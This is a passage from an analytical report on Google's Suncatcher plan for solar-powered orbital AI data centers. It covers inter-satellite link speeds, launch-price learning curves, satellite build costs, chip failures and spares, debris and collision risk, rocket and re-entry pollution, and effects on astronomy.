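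An operator could also send data through communications satellites, as *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* proposes. The paper estimates that a data center running AI models for users typically needs about 20 Gbps for every 2 megawatts, or 200 Gbps for a 20-megawatt one. A Starlink satellite can send about 20 Gbps to the ground, so ten would be enough. At the paper's upper limit of 10,000 to 20,000 Gbps, which allows for users sending a lot of video and audio, the same data center would need the full capacity of 500 to 1,000 Starlink satellites.

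Sun and colleagues regard the gap between petabit links inside a data center and gigabit links to the ground as the main limit on computing in orbit. They suggest sending compact summaries of the relevant information instead of raw data. The gap also makes it impractical to split a training job between orbit and the ground. Engineers would have to upload the training data once, or launch it with the satellites, and keep the rest of the work in the cluster.

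### Work that can do without tight links

Much of what people use AI for could run on a single satellite, without the formation. A satellite with 48 Trillium TPUs would have 1,536 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, enough for a model with about 700 billion weights at two bytes each, with a little room left for users' conversations. Ordinary cables could connect the chips within each satellite, so the satellites could fly far apart and each answer its own users.

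*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* takes this approach, using copper wires to connect computing panels half a meter apart at 800 Gbps, the speed Google's bench test reached in each direction with light. According to ServerNews' *Орбитальный ЦОД Google Suncatcher вышел на связь и написал хайку* (2026), a Russian summary of TechCrunch's reporting, Google is almost alone in planning links fast enough for satellites to compute together. Starcloud and Cowboy Space intend to run each model on a single satellite, and SpaceX's satellites would be too far apart to share a job.

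Other work also splits easily into independent pieces. Satellites could analyze pictures of the Earth, test a finished model on thousands of questions, or train many small models with different settings. They could also help train a large model by generating practice answers it learns from, while chips on the ground adjust its weights.

Even large-scale training may need less communication in future. Some methods let each group of chips work alone for hundreds of steps before comparing results. In the 81-satellite example, sharing 400 gigabytes once every 500 steps would add 32 seconds, or less than 1%, to about 83 minutes of computing, even at 100 Gbps. But the groups' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so reaching the same quality can take more computing overall. Each satellite also has to hold everything it needs for its own steps.

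If flying the satellites in close formation proved too difficult, Google could still run an inference service in orbit, but its competitors could do the same with simpler satellites.

### What the 2027 pair has to show

Google's next two satellites will be the first to test any of this in orbit. Beals wrote in 2025 that the mission would test how Google's models and TPUs work in orbit, and whether satellites connected by laser can share machine-learning jobs. Planet, which is building both satellites, says they will fly in tandem with fast links between them. De Selding reports in *Dazzled by the vision of 1000s of satellites for orbital data centers* that they will use Planet's Owl platform with longer solar panels. That fits Stanciuc's report that they will generate more power than the October satellite.

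Google has not announced a target for the link's speed, the distance between the satellites or how long the link should last. Its research does suggest some reasonable standards:

- **Speed:** anything above 100 Gbps would beat the commercial links in Google's survey, and more than 400 Gbps would beat Laser Starcom's result. Reaching 800 Gbps in each direction would repeat the bench test in orbit. Only about 10 Tbps would prove the full design.
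- **Distance and duration:** the link should work at a few kilometers or less and recover by itself after an interruption. It should also survive weeks of heating and cooling, which can bend a telescope's mount by more than a microradian.
- **Formation:** the satellites should keep their planned distance for months, using about as much fuel as the models predict.
- **Shared work:** a training job split between the satellites should produce the same model as an identical job on the ground, and finish almost twice as fast as on one satellite.

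Flying two satellites close together is the least novel part of the mission, since two German radar satellites, TerraSAR-X and TanDEM-X, began flying in formation a few hundred meters apart in 2010. A pair also avoids much of the difficulty of a cluster, because each satellite has only one neighbor to avoid and there is only one link, with no alternative route if it fails. Even a fully successful mission would therefore not test the 81-satellite formation.

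A successful training job could also make the link look better than it is. With a model of 1 billion weights, each satellite would send only 2 gigabytes per step, which takes 0.16 seconds at 100 Gbps and 0.02 seconds at 800 Gbps. If each step took several seconds to compute, the job would run well on a laser link that companies can already buy. Google would therefore have to measure the link's top speed separately, by sending test data as fast as the lasers can carry it.

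## Estimating when orbit could compete on cost

Even if the chips, radiators and lasers all work, Suncatcher's satellites still have to compete with data centers on the ground. Google has not published an estimate of the full cost. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make a narrower argument about launch:

- As SpaceX launches more cargo, its price per kilogram keeps falling at the historical rate and reaches $200 by about 2035.
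- A data center satellite weighs about as much per kilowatt as a Starlink satellite, and works for five years.
- Launching a kilowatt of power then costs about as much, per year of service, as a US data center pays for a kilowatt of electricity.
- At that point launch no longer makes orbital data centers too expensive.

The researchers say their estimate is not a full economic analysis. The plan needs cheap launch, but reaching $200 per kilogram would not by itself make computing in orbit cheaper than on the ground.

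### The launched power price

The paper's main measure is the launched power price, the cost of launching one kilowatt of satellite power for each year that the satellite works:

$$\text{launched power price} = \frac{\text{mass} \times \text{launch price per kg}}{\text{power} \times \text{years of service}}$$

A Starlink v2 mini weighs 575 kg, generates an estimated 28 kilowatts from its panels and should last five years. At $3,600 per kilogram, the paper's figure for a Falcon 9, launching the satellite costs about $2.1 million, or $14,700 per kilowatt-year. At $200 per kilogram, the launch costs $115,000, or about $810 per kilowatt-year.

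The result depends heavily on the satellite:

| Satellite | Mass | Power | Service life | Per kW-year at $3,600/kg | Per kW-year at $200/kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink v2 mini | 575 kg | 28 kW | 5 years | $14,700 | $810 |
| Starlink v1 | 260 kg | 7 kW | 5 years | $26,600 | $1,470 |
| Iridium | 860 kg | 2 kW | 12.5 years | $124,600 | $6,900 |
| OneWeb | 150 kg | 0.8 kW | 5 years | $135,800 | $7,500 |

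Starlink's satellites are a better guide to an orbital data center's power per kilogram than OneWeb's or Iridium's. OneWeb and Iridium built theirs to relay calls and data, so they had little reason to maximize that ratio.

For the ground, the researchers start from US electricity prices of $0.06 to $0.25 per kilowatt-hour. They multiply by the data center's overhead, the ratio of all the electricity it uses to the electricity that reaches the computers. This ranges from 1.09 to 1.4, and a year has 8,760 hours:

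- Cheapest: 0.06 × 1.09 × 8,760 = about $570 per kilowatt-year
- Most expensive: 0.25 × 1.4 × 8,760 = about $3,000 per kilowatt-year

At $3,600 per kilogram, launching a Starlink v2 mini costs 5 to 26 times as much per kilowatt-year as electricity on the ground. The launch cost would match the most expensive ground electricity at about $730 per kilogram and the cheapest at about $140, so $200 per kilogram is not a sharp threshold.

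The comparison favors orbit in one respect. The ground figure is for each kilowatt that reaches the computers, while the Starlink figure is for each kilowatt the panels generate in full sunlight. The earlier 48-TPU example needed panels rated at 39.3 kilowatts to supply its computers with a continuous 19.2 kilowatts. Adjusting for this difference roughly doubles the launched power price, from $810 to $1,660, which is still within the range of ground electricity prices but no longer near the bottom.

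### How a learning curve reaches $200

In many industries, the price of a product falls by a roughly constant percentage, called the learning rate, each time total output doubles. The rate for solar panels has been about 20% for more than 40 years. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues find a similar rate for SpaceX, whose launch price fell from at least $30,000 per kilogram on its first rocket, Falcon 1, to about $1,800 on Falcon Heavy. By then the company had launched about 400 tonnes in total.

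If the learning rate is r, the price P after launching a total mass M is

$$P = P_0\left(\frac{M}{M_0}\right)^{\log_2(1-r)}$$

where P₀ and M₀ are the starting price and mass. Getting from $1,800 to $200 means dividing the price by nine. Each doubling multiplies it by 0.8, so this takes log(1/9) ÷ log(0.8) = 9.85 doublings. Total mass must therefore grow by a factor of about 920, from 400 tonnes to nearly 370,000. At 200 tonnes per flight, SpaceX would need about 1,800 Starship flights, or 180 a year for ten years.

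The paper warns that the answer is very sensitive to its inputs. Reasonable choices of data gave learning rates from 18% to 24%, and the formula turns that modest spread into an enormous one:

| Starting price per kg | Tonnes already launched | Learning rate | Further tonnes needed | Flights at 200 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,800 | 400 | 24% | 100,000 | 510 |
| $1,800 | 400 | 20% (Google's case) | 370,000 | 1,800 |
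| $1,800 | 400 | 18% | 860,000 | 4,300 |
| $1,800 | 4,000 | 20% | 3.7 million | 18,000 |
| $3,360 | 4,000 | 20% | 26 million | 130,000 |
| $1,500 | 100 | 20% | 52,000 | 260 |

The rows with 4,000 tonnes use a rough estimate of what SpaceX has launched so far. It has more than 10,000 Starlink satellites in orbit, according to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, and most weigh between 260 and 575 kg. The $3,360 is a recent public price per kilogram for a Falcon 9 launch. The last row treats Starship as a new product that begins its own curve after its first 100 tonnes, at an assumed $1,500 per kilogram.

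If the 20% curve had held from 400 tonnes to 4,000, launches would now cost about $860 per kilogram. Falcon 9's public price is nearly four times that. SpaceX's own costs may well have followed the curve without prices falling to match, because it has faced little competition that would force it to pass on its savings. But a forecast of what Google will pay has to predict prices, and those have not followed the curve since Falcon Heavy.

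If SpaceX launched only 104,000 tonnes, 72% less than in Google's case, the price would still fall to $300 along the curve, and the launched power price of a Starlink v2 mini would be about $1,200.

Finding enough cargo for all those launches would be harder. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think launches are unlikely to grow this fast unless companies other than SpaceX create demand with large constellations, and they suggest AI in space as one source. Someone would therefore have to buy many launches while they were still too expensive. Adding up launch spending along Google's curve gives a total of about $110 billion before the price falls to $200 per kilogram.

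### What reusing Starship would save

The researchers also estimate SpaceX's costs directly, from the announced design of a future version of Starship. A rocket thrown away after one flight would cost about $460 per kilogram of cargo. Using every part ten times would lower that to $60 or less, and 100 times to about $15. Reuse can't lower the cost below about $8 per kilogram, which is the cost of the fuel alone.

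SpaceX would charge more than its costs. Even at a 75% profit margin, the highest estimate the researchers found, flying each Starship ten times would bring the price to about $240. With no reuse, the same margin would give a price of $1,840, roughly what Falcon Heavy already offers. This method is more convincing than the learning curve because it shows what the lower price requires SpaceX to do, which is to fly the same Starship repeatedly with little repair between flights.

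Starship first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, on its 14th flight, and released 26 Starlink V3 satellites. One of the upper stage's six engines shut down on the way up, according to *Starship (finally) reaches orbit* (Foust, 2026). SpaceX announced that it would give up on orbit, then changed its mind during the broadcast.

The next flight, in mid-November, carried another 26 satellites. The first stage had a fault and came down in the Gulf of Mexico instead of returning to its launch tower, according to EconoTimes' *Starship Reaches Orbit as Super Heavy Splashes Down in the Gulf* (2026). Jewett (2026), in *SpaceX Catches Starship In Landing After Orbital Flight for First Time*, reported that SpaceX caught the upper stage on its return. This matters more for Google's forecast than any other result this year, because SpaceX never recovered the upper stage of Falcon 9. SpaceX still has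 to show it can fly a recovered upper stage again quickly and cheaply.

Google does not appear to have revised its 1,800-flight estimate in 2026, but Starship's payload is a reason to do so. Starship is designed to carry more than 100 tonnes, according to *Starship's real test may begin after launch* (Galinger, 2026), while Google assumed 200. At 100 tonnes per flight, the estimate roughly doubles to about 3,700 flights. If each V3 satellite weighs about 2 tonnes, Starship's two orbital flights each carried only about 52 tonnes of satellites.

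### Prices that customers pay today

SpaceX has not published a price per kilogram for Starship. Turyshev cites a public Falcon 9 price of $74 million for up to 22 tonnes, which gives the $3,360 per kilogram in the table. A customer pays that rate only if its payload uses the full 22 tonnes.

Small satellites cost more per kilogram to launch. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Launch-Price Paradox* (2026), SpaceX charges $7,000 per kilogram on its 2026 rideshares, the kind of flight that carried Google's prototype, and $7,500 on those in 2027. The rate was $5,000 in 2019. Inflation explains part of the increase, but Suncatcher needs launch prices to fall.

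Google's researchers expect rivals such as Blue Origin and Rocket Lab to push prices down. But on 9 November Rocket Lab raised the price of its Neutron rocket, which has never flown, from $55 million to $70 million. The company has sold the first 16 flights, and the next ones on offer are in the 2030s. Aviation Week's *New Calculus Emerges For Space Launch Economics* reports that rocket makers doubt competition will cause prices to collapse.

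Cheap launches may also help SpaceX more than Google. SpaceX plans its own data centers in orbit and can launch them at cost, while Google has to pay the market price. If Starship costs SpaceX $60 per kilogram to fly, orbital computing could become competitive for SpaceX years before it does for its customers. Choosing Blue Origin for the 2029 mission gives Google a second supplier, but one flight won't show what Blue Origin would charge for hundreds.

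### The cost of the satellite itself

Google compares the cost of launching a satellite with the electricity bill of a data center on the ground. The comparison leaves out chips, which is reasonable because both kinds of data center need them. But it also leaves out the cost of building the satellite and the cost of the ground data center's buildings, cooling and electrical equipment.

Turyshev, at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, compares the costs of data centers in orbit and on the ground. A satellite needs 34 to 59 kg of hardware for each kilowatt that reaches its computers, including 17 kg of solar panels and 12.5 kg of radiators. On the ground, the equivalent buildings and equipment cost $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. At 40 kg per kilowatt, an orbital data center can match that cost only if building and launching the satellite costs no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram in total.

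Falcon 9's launch price alone is 3.4 to 13.5 times that allowance. If launch fell to $200 per kilogram, $50 to $800 per kilogram would be left for building the satellite. A laptop costs about as much per kilogram as the top of that range, and a family car costs about half as much as the bottom. The bottom of the range looks out of reach because a satellite has to survive launch, vacuum and radiation without repairs.

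This test compares only up-front costs. Operators on the ground also pay for electricity, which favors orbit, but their buildings last much longer than a satellite's five years. If a building and its equipment last 15 years, spreading their cost over that time and adding Google's electricity figures gives $1,240 to $5,670 per kilowatt-year. A satellite can match this only if building and launching it costs $150 to $710 per kilogram, somewhat less than Turyshev allows. Adding interest at 8% raises the range slightly, to between $170 and $770.

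The next table applies the same 40 kg per kilowatt and five-year life to different prices, without interest. The building costs are illustrative:

| Launch per kg | Building the satellite per kg | Up-front cost per kW | Cost per kW-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,360 | $1,000 | $174,000 | $34,900 |
| $200 | $1,000 | $48,000 | $9,600 |
| $200 | $300 | $20,000 | $4,000 |
| $60 | $300 | $14,400 | $2,900 |

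Cheaper launches make by far the largest difference at first. Once launch costs fall to $200 per kilogram, however, a satellite that costs $1,000 per kilogram to build accounts for five-sixths of the total, and orbit would still cost $8,000 per kilowatt-year even if launches were free. Google says almost nothing about this part of the cost in its argument. Only mass production is likely to reduce it enough, and Google has built one satellite so far.

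Smaller costs, such as insurance, operations and links to the ground, also reduce the allowance, by $25 per kilogram for each extra $1,000 per kilowatt. Insurance could be expensive because the chips are valuable. *The Cost and Network Limits* paper puts the computing hardware for a one-gigawatt data center at $12 billion to $20 billion, or $12,000 to $20,000 per kilowatt. A one-time premium of 5% on the chips alone would cost $600 to $1,000 per kilowatt.

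The cost of ground stations per kilowatt depends on the size of the data center. Turyshev assumes each laser station costs $5 million to $50 million. Even at $5 million, one station would add $5,000 per kilowatt to the cost of a one-megawatt data center, using up $125 of the allowance. The same station would add only $5 per kilowatt to a one-gigawatt data center.

### Idle time, lost satellites and aging chips

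Chips are so expensive that leaving them idle can cost more than the electricity to run them. Chips that cost $16,000 per kilowatt and are written off over five years lose $3,200 in value per kilowatt each year, more than the highest annual electricity cost in Google's range. If new chips wait six months to go into a satellite, reach orbit and pass their checks, the delay wastes $1,600 per kilowatt. Repeated interruptions to training jobs waste money in the same way.

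Some satellites will also fail early. If each has a constant risk λ of failing per year and a planned life of T years, the average cost of the computing delivered rises by a factor of

$$\frac{\lambda T}{1-e^{-\lambda T}}$$

If about one satellite in ten is lost each year (λ = 0.1), the factor over five years is 1.27. Doubling λ to 0.2 raises the factor to 1.58. In the table's $4,000 case, a factor of 1.27 would bring the cost to about $5,100 per kilowatt-year, near the top of the range for the ground.

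Chips lose value even when they keep working, because newer ones do more with the same power. Turyshev's example assumes that chips on the ground improve by 20% a year, which, together with a failure risk of 0.1, raises the penalty to 1.93. This penalty is too harsh for a comparison with the ground, because installed chips there fall behind just as fast. Orbit adds a delay before chips enter service, and replacing them means also replacing everything around them, including panels and radiators, whereas an operator on the ground can put new chips in the same building.

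One advantage of orbit is that an operator can keep earning from old chips for as long as they run, because a satellite's power has no other use. On the ground, a data center short of grid power may scrap working chips to free electricity for better ones. If satellites lasted ten years instead of five, building and launching them would cost half as much per year. That would help orbit compete more than most plausible improvements in solar panels would, but nobody has yet kept a data center chip running in orbit for ten years.

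### Independent estimates

Forethought's study, published in May 2026, is more favorable to orbit than Turyshev's. It finds that solar power in space would cost the same as continuous off-grid power on the ground if launch prices fell from roughly $1,500 per kilogram today to about $250. At about $50, solar power in space would be cheaper than any current power source on the ground.

Its comparison with off-grid power makes $250 easier to justify, because off-grid operators need their own generators or large batteries, and their power usually costs more than electricity from the grid. The comparison is still sensible for companies that can't get a grid connection, and several already run data centers on their own gas turbines. Forethought also finds that an orbital data center may need about 38% more solar panels, racks, cooling and other non-computing hardware over five years, because nobody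 can replace its failed chips.

*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, from Eindhoven University of Technology, treats launch as a minor expense once it costs $200 per kilogram. It uses Elon Musk's figure of 100 kilowatts per tonne, so a one-gigawatt data center in orbit would weigh 10,000 tonnes and would cost $2 billion to launch. A comparable data center on the ground costs $35 billion to $60 billion to build.

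Musk's satellites are very light for their power, at 40 kg per kilowatt. Satellites totaling a gigawatt would weigh 40,000 tonnes and cost $8 billion to launch at $200 per kg, which is noticeable but much less than the cost of the data center. At Falcon 9's current price, the launch would cost about $134 billion.

The same paper shows that free sunlight would save relatively little. It puts the energy bill of a one-gigawatt data center at $0.6 billion a year, or $3 billion over five years, which is 5% to 9% of the cost of construction. Orbit would have to save much more on electrical equipment, cooling, land and buildings, which together cost roughly $27 billion to $41 billion, but a satellite needs its own version of most of these. The paper concludes that running models in orbit may be feasible but that training the largest ones there is unlikely to be competitive, mainly because links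 between satellites are slower than a data center's network.

*Deep Tech to Space* (2026), which the European Space Agency helped fund, also reports that data centers in space can't yet compete on cost. It leaves a complete comparison, including the total cost of ownership, to future work. Turyshev's conditions are the most useful of these results because they cover both the satellite and its launch, though they don't include a date.

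Companies with a stake in the outcome give higher break-even launch prices. Starcloud's chief executive, Philip Johnston, told Sequoia Capital that orbit would break even at about $500 per kilogram. He compared the cost of launch with the cost of land, batteries and solar panels on the ground, and called launch the main additional cost in space, which is true only if satellites are cheap to build.

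### A warning from inside Google

The most pessimistic figure comes from Amanda Peterson Corio, Google's global head of data center energy, who said that data centers in space could cost up to 100 times as much as those on the ground, according to TechRadar's *Just a moonshot?*. She advised exploring all the options on Earth first.

A ground data center costs around $50,000 per kilowatt including its chips, so Corio's figure of 100 times as much would be $5 million. Launching 40 kg on a Falcon 9 would cost only $134,000. Nearly all the rest would have to be the cost of building the satellite, about $120,000 per kilogram. That is plausible for a one-off spacecraft, and a one-kilowatt prototype could easily cost $5 million, but it is far too high for satellites mass-produced by the thousand. Corio's figure is therefore reasonable for today but a poor guide to the mid-2030s.

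Corio also said that the United States has enough power, and that permits and grid studies delay data centers. If so, governments could approve grid connections faster, which would cost far less than 1,800 Starship flights and could remove much of orbit's advantage.

Until they do, some companies might pay extra for orbit to avoid waiting. TechRadar reports that SpaceX's finance chief told investors that new computing equipment pays for itself in under a year at current rental prices. At those prices, a satellite that works for five years could cost about five times as much as equipment on the ground and still break even. But rental prices would have to stay that high for all five years, even as new chips entered the market. A company that wants to avoid waiting can also install gas turbines instead of developing a new kind of spacecraft.

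### Beals and Musk on timing

Beals told NPR that computing in orbit would take more than five years to become cheaper than on the ground. Forethought expects it to become competitive with present-day data centers in three to five years, between 2029 and 2031, if Starship's development stays on track. Beals's view is better supported, because Google forecasts that launch prices will not fall to $200 per kilogram until around 2035, and orbital computing would also need cheap, mass-produced AI satellites by then.

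Musk is far more optimistic. In October 2025 he predicted that space would be the cheapest place for AI computing within two to three years, or by October 2028 at the latest. He has also called space the only way to scale, which is a separate claim because orbital computing could be cheaper and still too small to matter. To meet his deadline on cost, SpaceX would have to cut the cost of building and launching AI satellites from tens of thousands of dollars per kilowatt-year to a few thousand within two years.

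The claim about scale would require more launches than Google forecasts. Turyshev cites projections that US data centers will add 3.4 to 9.2 gigawatts of average demand a year between 2023 and 2028. The 180 Starship flights a year that Google forecasts, at 200 tonnes each, could launch only 0.9 gigawatts of data centers a year at 40 kg per kilowatt, even if they carried nothing else. At that rate, orbit could not take over most of the growth, whatever it cost.

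TechRadar reports an even bolder prediction, that the computing SpaceX puts into orbit each month will probably overtake computing on the ground around the end of 2028. Even with Musk's very light satellites, matching the projected growth in the United States alone would take 28 to 77 Starship flights a month, each carrying 100 tonnes. With satellites weighing 40 kg per kilowatt, it would take more than 110. In its paperwork for investors, SpaceX warns that its orbital data centers might never become commercially viable.

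## Planning for failures, debris and pollution

When a TPU fails in one of Google's data centers, a technician replaces it. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call this "obviously impracticable in space" and write that the simplest alternative is to launch more chips than the satellite needs.

### How many spare chips?

The answer depends on how often TPUs fail in orbit, which nobody has measured. Suppose 5% of the working chips fail each year. After five years 0.95⁵, or 77%, would still work, so the 48-TPU satellite from the earlier examples would finish with about 37. The table shows how many chips it would have to carry at launch to finish with 48:

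| Yearly failure rate | Chips left after five years, starting with 48 | Launch this many to have 48 left on average | Launch this many to be about 95% sure of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 43 | 53 | 57 |
| 5% | 37 | 62 | 69 |
| 10% | 28 | 81 | 94 |

These figures assume that chips fail independently and that spares age as fast as the other chips. A failed host computer or coolant pump would stop several working TPUs at once, so those parts need spares too.

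However, carrying a few spares and accepting a gradual decline looks like better value than guaranteeing 48 working chips on the last day, at least for inference. With no spares and a 5% annual failure rate, the satellite would average about 42 working chips over five years, a loss of 12%. The first spare would be useful within about five months, but the 21st would probably never be used. Forethought's estimate that orbit needs 38% more non-computing hardware is more pessimistic, and would correspond to about 13% of chips failing each year.

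Software can make the decline less disruptive. Li and colleagues expect operators to restart systems remotely, return to older software, restore saved work and keep damaged satellites running at reduced capacity. Google's researchers also point to training methods that exchange less data and so cope better with network faults.

Robots might eventually do some repairs. In 2020 a Northrop Grumman spacecraft docked with a communications satellite that was running low on fuel and took over its steering. Replacing a tray of chips would be much harder, because the satellite would need doors, connectors and coolant couplings that a robot could operate. A cluster would be a good place to try this because one robot could visit 81 satellites using very little fuel. The operator could also retire a satellite early and launch a new one with faster chips, but this makes sense only if satellites become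 cheap.

Brandon Lucia of Carnegie Mellon told NPR that being in orbit multiplies the cost and complexity of upkeep "by a factor of 10, maybe a factor of 100". This rough estimate helps explain why spares look better than repairs. If a technician's time for one swap costs $100 on Earth, the higher factor would make it $10,000 in orbit, which might pay for a spare chip. Launching even a 100 kg repair robot would cost $700,000 at SpaceX's current rideshare price.

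### What could hit a cluster

Google's example orbit is sun-synchronous, and *Google's plan to put data centers in the sky* (Akhavan-Tafti, 2025) calls sun-synchronous orbit the most congested part of low Earth orbit. Two of the worst debris events happened not far above Google's planned altitude of 650 km. China destroyed one of its own weather satellites at about 860 km in 2007, and a working Iridium satellite hit a dead Russian one at about 790 km in 2009. Each event left thousands of pieces large enough to track, which pass through lower orbits as they fall.

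Counts of debris across all orbits vary. Akhavan-Tafti, a space scientist at the University of Michigan, says the US Space Force tracks over 40,000 objects larger than a softball. In *Why Mega-Constellations Have a Hidden Space Junk Blind Spot*, Tomaswick (2026) gives a count of more than 30,000, plus about a million bullet-sized pieces too small to see from the ground.

As a rough estimate, up to 20 tracked objects a year would fly through the 81-satellite cluster, nearly all of them through the gaps between satellites. This assumes that 5,000 such objects are spread evenly between altitudes of 600 and 800 km and typically pass at 10 km per second. If each satellite has 180 square meters of panels and never dodges, the cluster would be hit at most once every five or six years.

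Smaller debris is far more common. Akhavan-Tafti estimates that the cluster would encounter a piece larger than a grain of sand every five seconds. That rate is plausible only as a count of pieces crossing the whole cluster, which is 2 km long and 1 km high. The satellites fill less than 1% of that area, so a piece would hit one of them about every nine minutes, and any particular satellite about twice a day.

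Most of those hits would leave tiny pits. In 2016, a larger particle, a few millimeters across, struck a solar panel on Sentinel-1A, a European radar satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit at about 700 km. The impact damaged an area about 40 cm wide, but the satellite kept working with slightly less power.

### Could one collision destroy all 81?

The satellites in the cluster all travel in nearly the same direction at nearly the same speed. In Google's example, neighbors move at about 0.1 meters per second relative to each other, and satellites on opposite sides of the cluster at about one meter per second, a slow walk. A collision at that speed could break solar panels or tangle two satellites together, but would not shatter them. Akhavan-Tafti's comparison of the cluster to 81 cars racing at 17,500 miles per hour, less than 200 meters apart, therefore exaggerates the danger a dead satellite poses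 to its neighbors.

Debris from outside is much more destructive. A half-kilogram object moving at 10 km per second could completely break up a 575 kg satellite if it hit the main body. NASA's standard breakup model predicts that such a collision would produce about 31,000 fragments larger than a centimeter. If they flew off evenly in all directions, up to 250 would hit other satellites in the cluster. The real number should be lower because, in Google's flat layout, the satellites' panels are almost edge-on to each other.

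Akhavan-Tafti warns that this could start a cascade that destroys the cluster and scatters millions of new pieces. Losing the cluster is possible, but millions of pieces would probably not be created immediately. Most fragments would fly off at a few hundred meters per second or less, about as fast as an air-gun pellet. They could crack solar cells, puncture radiators and disable many satellites, but few would have enough energy to shatter one.

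The fragments would become more dangerous within months, because the Earth's equatorial bulge would turn their orbits at different rates until some crossed the cluster's path at more than a kilometer per second. Satellites disabled by the first collision could not dodge them. Fragments at 650 km can stay in orbit for years or decades, so they would also endanger other operators' satellites.

### Dodging debris and leaving orbit

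Operators move satellites early to avoid tracked objects. Akhavan-Tafti reports that Starlink satellites made 144,404 avoidance maneuvers in the first half of 2025. That is about one per satellite every nine or ten days.

The satellites in a cluster would have to move together. Changing a satellite's speed by one centimeter per second 12 hours before a predicted close pass shifts it about 1.3 km along its orbit. Forty such maneuvers a year, each followed by a second to return, would need a total velocity change of only 0.8 meters per second. But if one satellite's push were 5% too strong, the error would carry it almost to its neighbor's position within a day.

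Google's paper proposes flight-control software that uses machine learning to keep the satellites close together without collisions. It also mentions the side-to-side motion described earlier, which would help a dead satellite drift safely past its neighbors. It does not explain how the cluster would avoid debris.

Akhavan-Tafti wants future satellites to detect small debris themselves and dodge it in real time, which looks unrealistic for satellites with electric thrusters. A sensor that spotted a piece 100 km away would give about ten seconds' warning. Moving a 575 kg satellite 10 meters in that time takes more than 100 newtons, hundreds of times what a typical electric thruster provides. Designers would do better to divide the solar panels and cooling loops into sections, so that a small puncture disables only one section.

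An operator that used two clusters to avoid the shadow season would also have to keep them from colliding. The clusters would travel in nearly opposite directions and cross paths above the equator at a relative speed of almost 15 km per second. The simplest precaution is to fly them at different altitudes.

A 2022 rule from the FCC, the US radio regulator, gives operators five years after a mission ends to remove a satellite from orbit. Lowering a 575 kg satellite from 650 to 300 km would take about 7 kg of propellant, more than ten times the 0.6 kg needed to hold formation for five years. Drag from the thin air would then bring it down within weeks or months. A failed satellite cannot lower its own orbit, so if 1% of an 8,000-satellite constellation failed, 80 would remain in orbit.

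Regulators may also underestimate the total risk. In a paper reported by Tomaswick, Federico Toson of the University of Padova argues that the mathematics they use to judge safety in crowded orbits is fundamentally flawed. Any limit set per satellite allows the total risk to grow with the number of satellites. The US benchmark for a collision with a large object is a one in 1,000 chance over a satellite's life, so 8,000 satellites that only just met it would have about eight collisions.

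### Less water and land, more rocket exhaust

A one-gigawatt data center that evaporates a liter of water for every kilowatt-hour uses almost 9 billion liters a year. Satellites would use no water for cooling, and would need little land and almost no grid power. This would benefit towns near data centers, although closed cooling systems such as Google's Brazos can save much of the water used by data centers on the ground.

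Launching satellites adds pollution from rockets. A fully loaded Starship carries very roughly 1,100 tonnes of methane, which would produce about 3,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If it launched 100 tonnes of satellites weighing 40 kg per kilowatt, and they ran continuously for five years, the exhaust would add 28 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour of computing. Average electricity from the US grid produces about 370 grams. The launch emissions would be lower than those of a gas turbine but higher than those of a wind farm or a nuclear plant, which produce around 10 to 15 grams per kilowatt-hour over their whole lives.

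The 28-gram figure leaves out many emissions, including those from making the fuel and building the satellites. Starship's two orbital flights also carried only about half the cargo assumed in the calculation, which would double the figure. With everything included, computing in orbit could easily emit more carbon than computing on the ground.

Rockets emit black carbon, or soot, as well as carbon dioxide. *Space data centers could end stargazing as we know it* (Novelly, 2026) describes a report that warns about this soot, prepared for the Innovation for Cool Earth Forum, the Japanese government's annual conference. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but rockets release some of it much higher, where it can absorb sunlight for years.

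The Space Review argues that long-term forecasts often misrepresent rocket pollution. It blames most of the harm on solid-fuel rockets, heavy hydrocarbon fuels such as kerosene, and aluminum upper stages that burn up after one use. A reusable steel rocket that burns methane, like Starship, should avoid much of this. But this argument doesn't cover the satellites, which also burn up when they come down.

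A gigawatt of satellites would weigh about 40,000 tonnes, so replacing them every five years would mean burning up 8,000 tonnes a year. If a third of that is aluminum, the satellites would add about 2,700 tonnes of it to the atmosphere each year, nearly 20 times what meteoroids are thought to bring in. Burning aluminum forms tiny oxide particles, and chemical reactions on their surfaces can help chlorine destroy ozone.

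Nobody can yet reliably estimate how much ozone would be lost. The AIRL working group (2026), a European research group, has proposed a program to measure emissions from launches and re-entries and find out how they affect ozone and the climate. Burning up satellites also destroys material that recyclers could recover on the ground. SatNews' *Orbital Data Center Constellations Face Scrutiny Over Atmospheric Re-entry Pollution* (2026) lists electronic waste among the concerns.

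In a filing with the FCC, SpaceX (2026) offered to launch its data centers in phases, monitor the atmosphere and make changes as needed while the system grows. This is sensible but may not be enough, because particles from a re-entry can take years to drift down to the ozone layer. Thousands more satellites could be in orbit by the time the effects of the first ones were measurable.

David Sandalow of Columbia University, the Cool Earth report's lead author, told Novelly that if companies build data centers in space, "it should happen slowly and with care". One cluster of 81 satellites would cause little pollution. The case for caution is much stronger for constellations of thousands. Their owners and customers would get most of the benefits, while everyone would share the damage to the atmosphere.

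### A brighter night sky

The same report warns that satellites could outnumber stars among the most visible points of light for much of the night in much of the world. The European Southern Observatory, which runs large telescopes in Chile, has also objected to SpaceX's plan for a million satellites. In *The ESO is Deeply Concerned About Space Data Centers*, Gough (2026) expects tens of thousands of future satellites to be far brighter than today's.

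Google's choice of orbit would limit the damage to astronomy. From the tropics, a dawn-dusk satellite at 650 km is above the horizon only within about an hour and 40 minutes of 6 a.m. or 6 p.m., so it would disrupt observations near twilight but not in the middle of the night. Nearer the poles, it would be visible for longer.

From directly below, Google's cluster would look about a third as wide as the Moon, with its 81 satellites too close together for most people to tell apart. If each satellite alone were barely visible, together they would be about as bright as one of the 20 brightest stars. But because they fly close together, a telescope would have to avoid one bright swarm instead of 81 separate satellites.

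### Permission to launch

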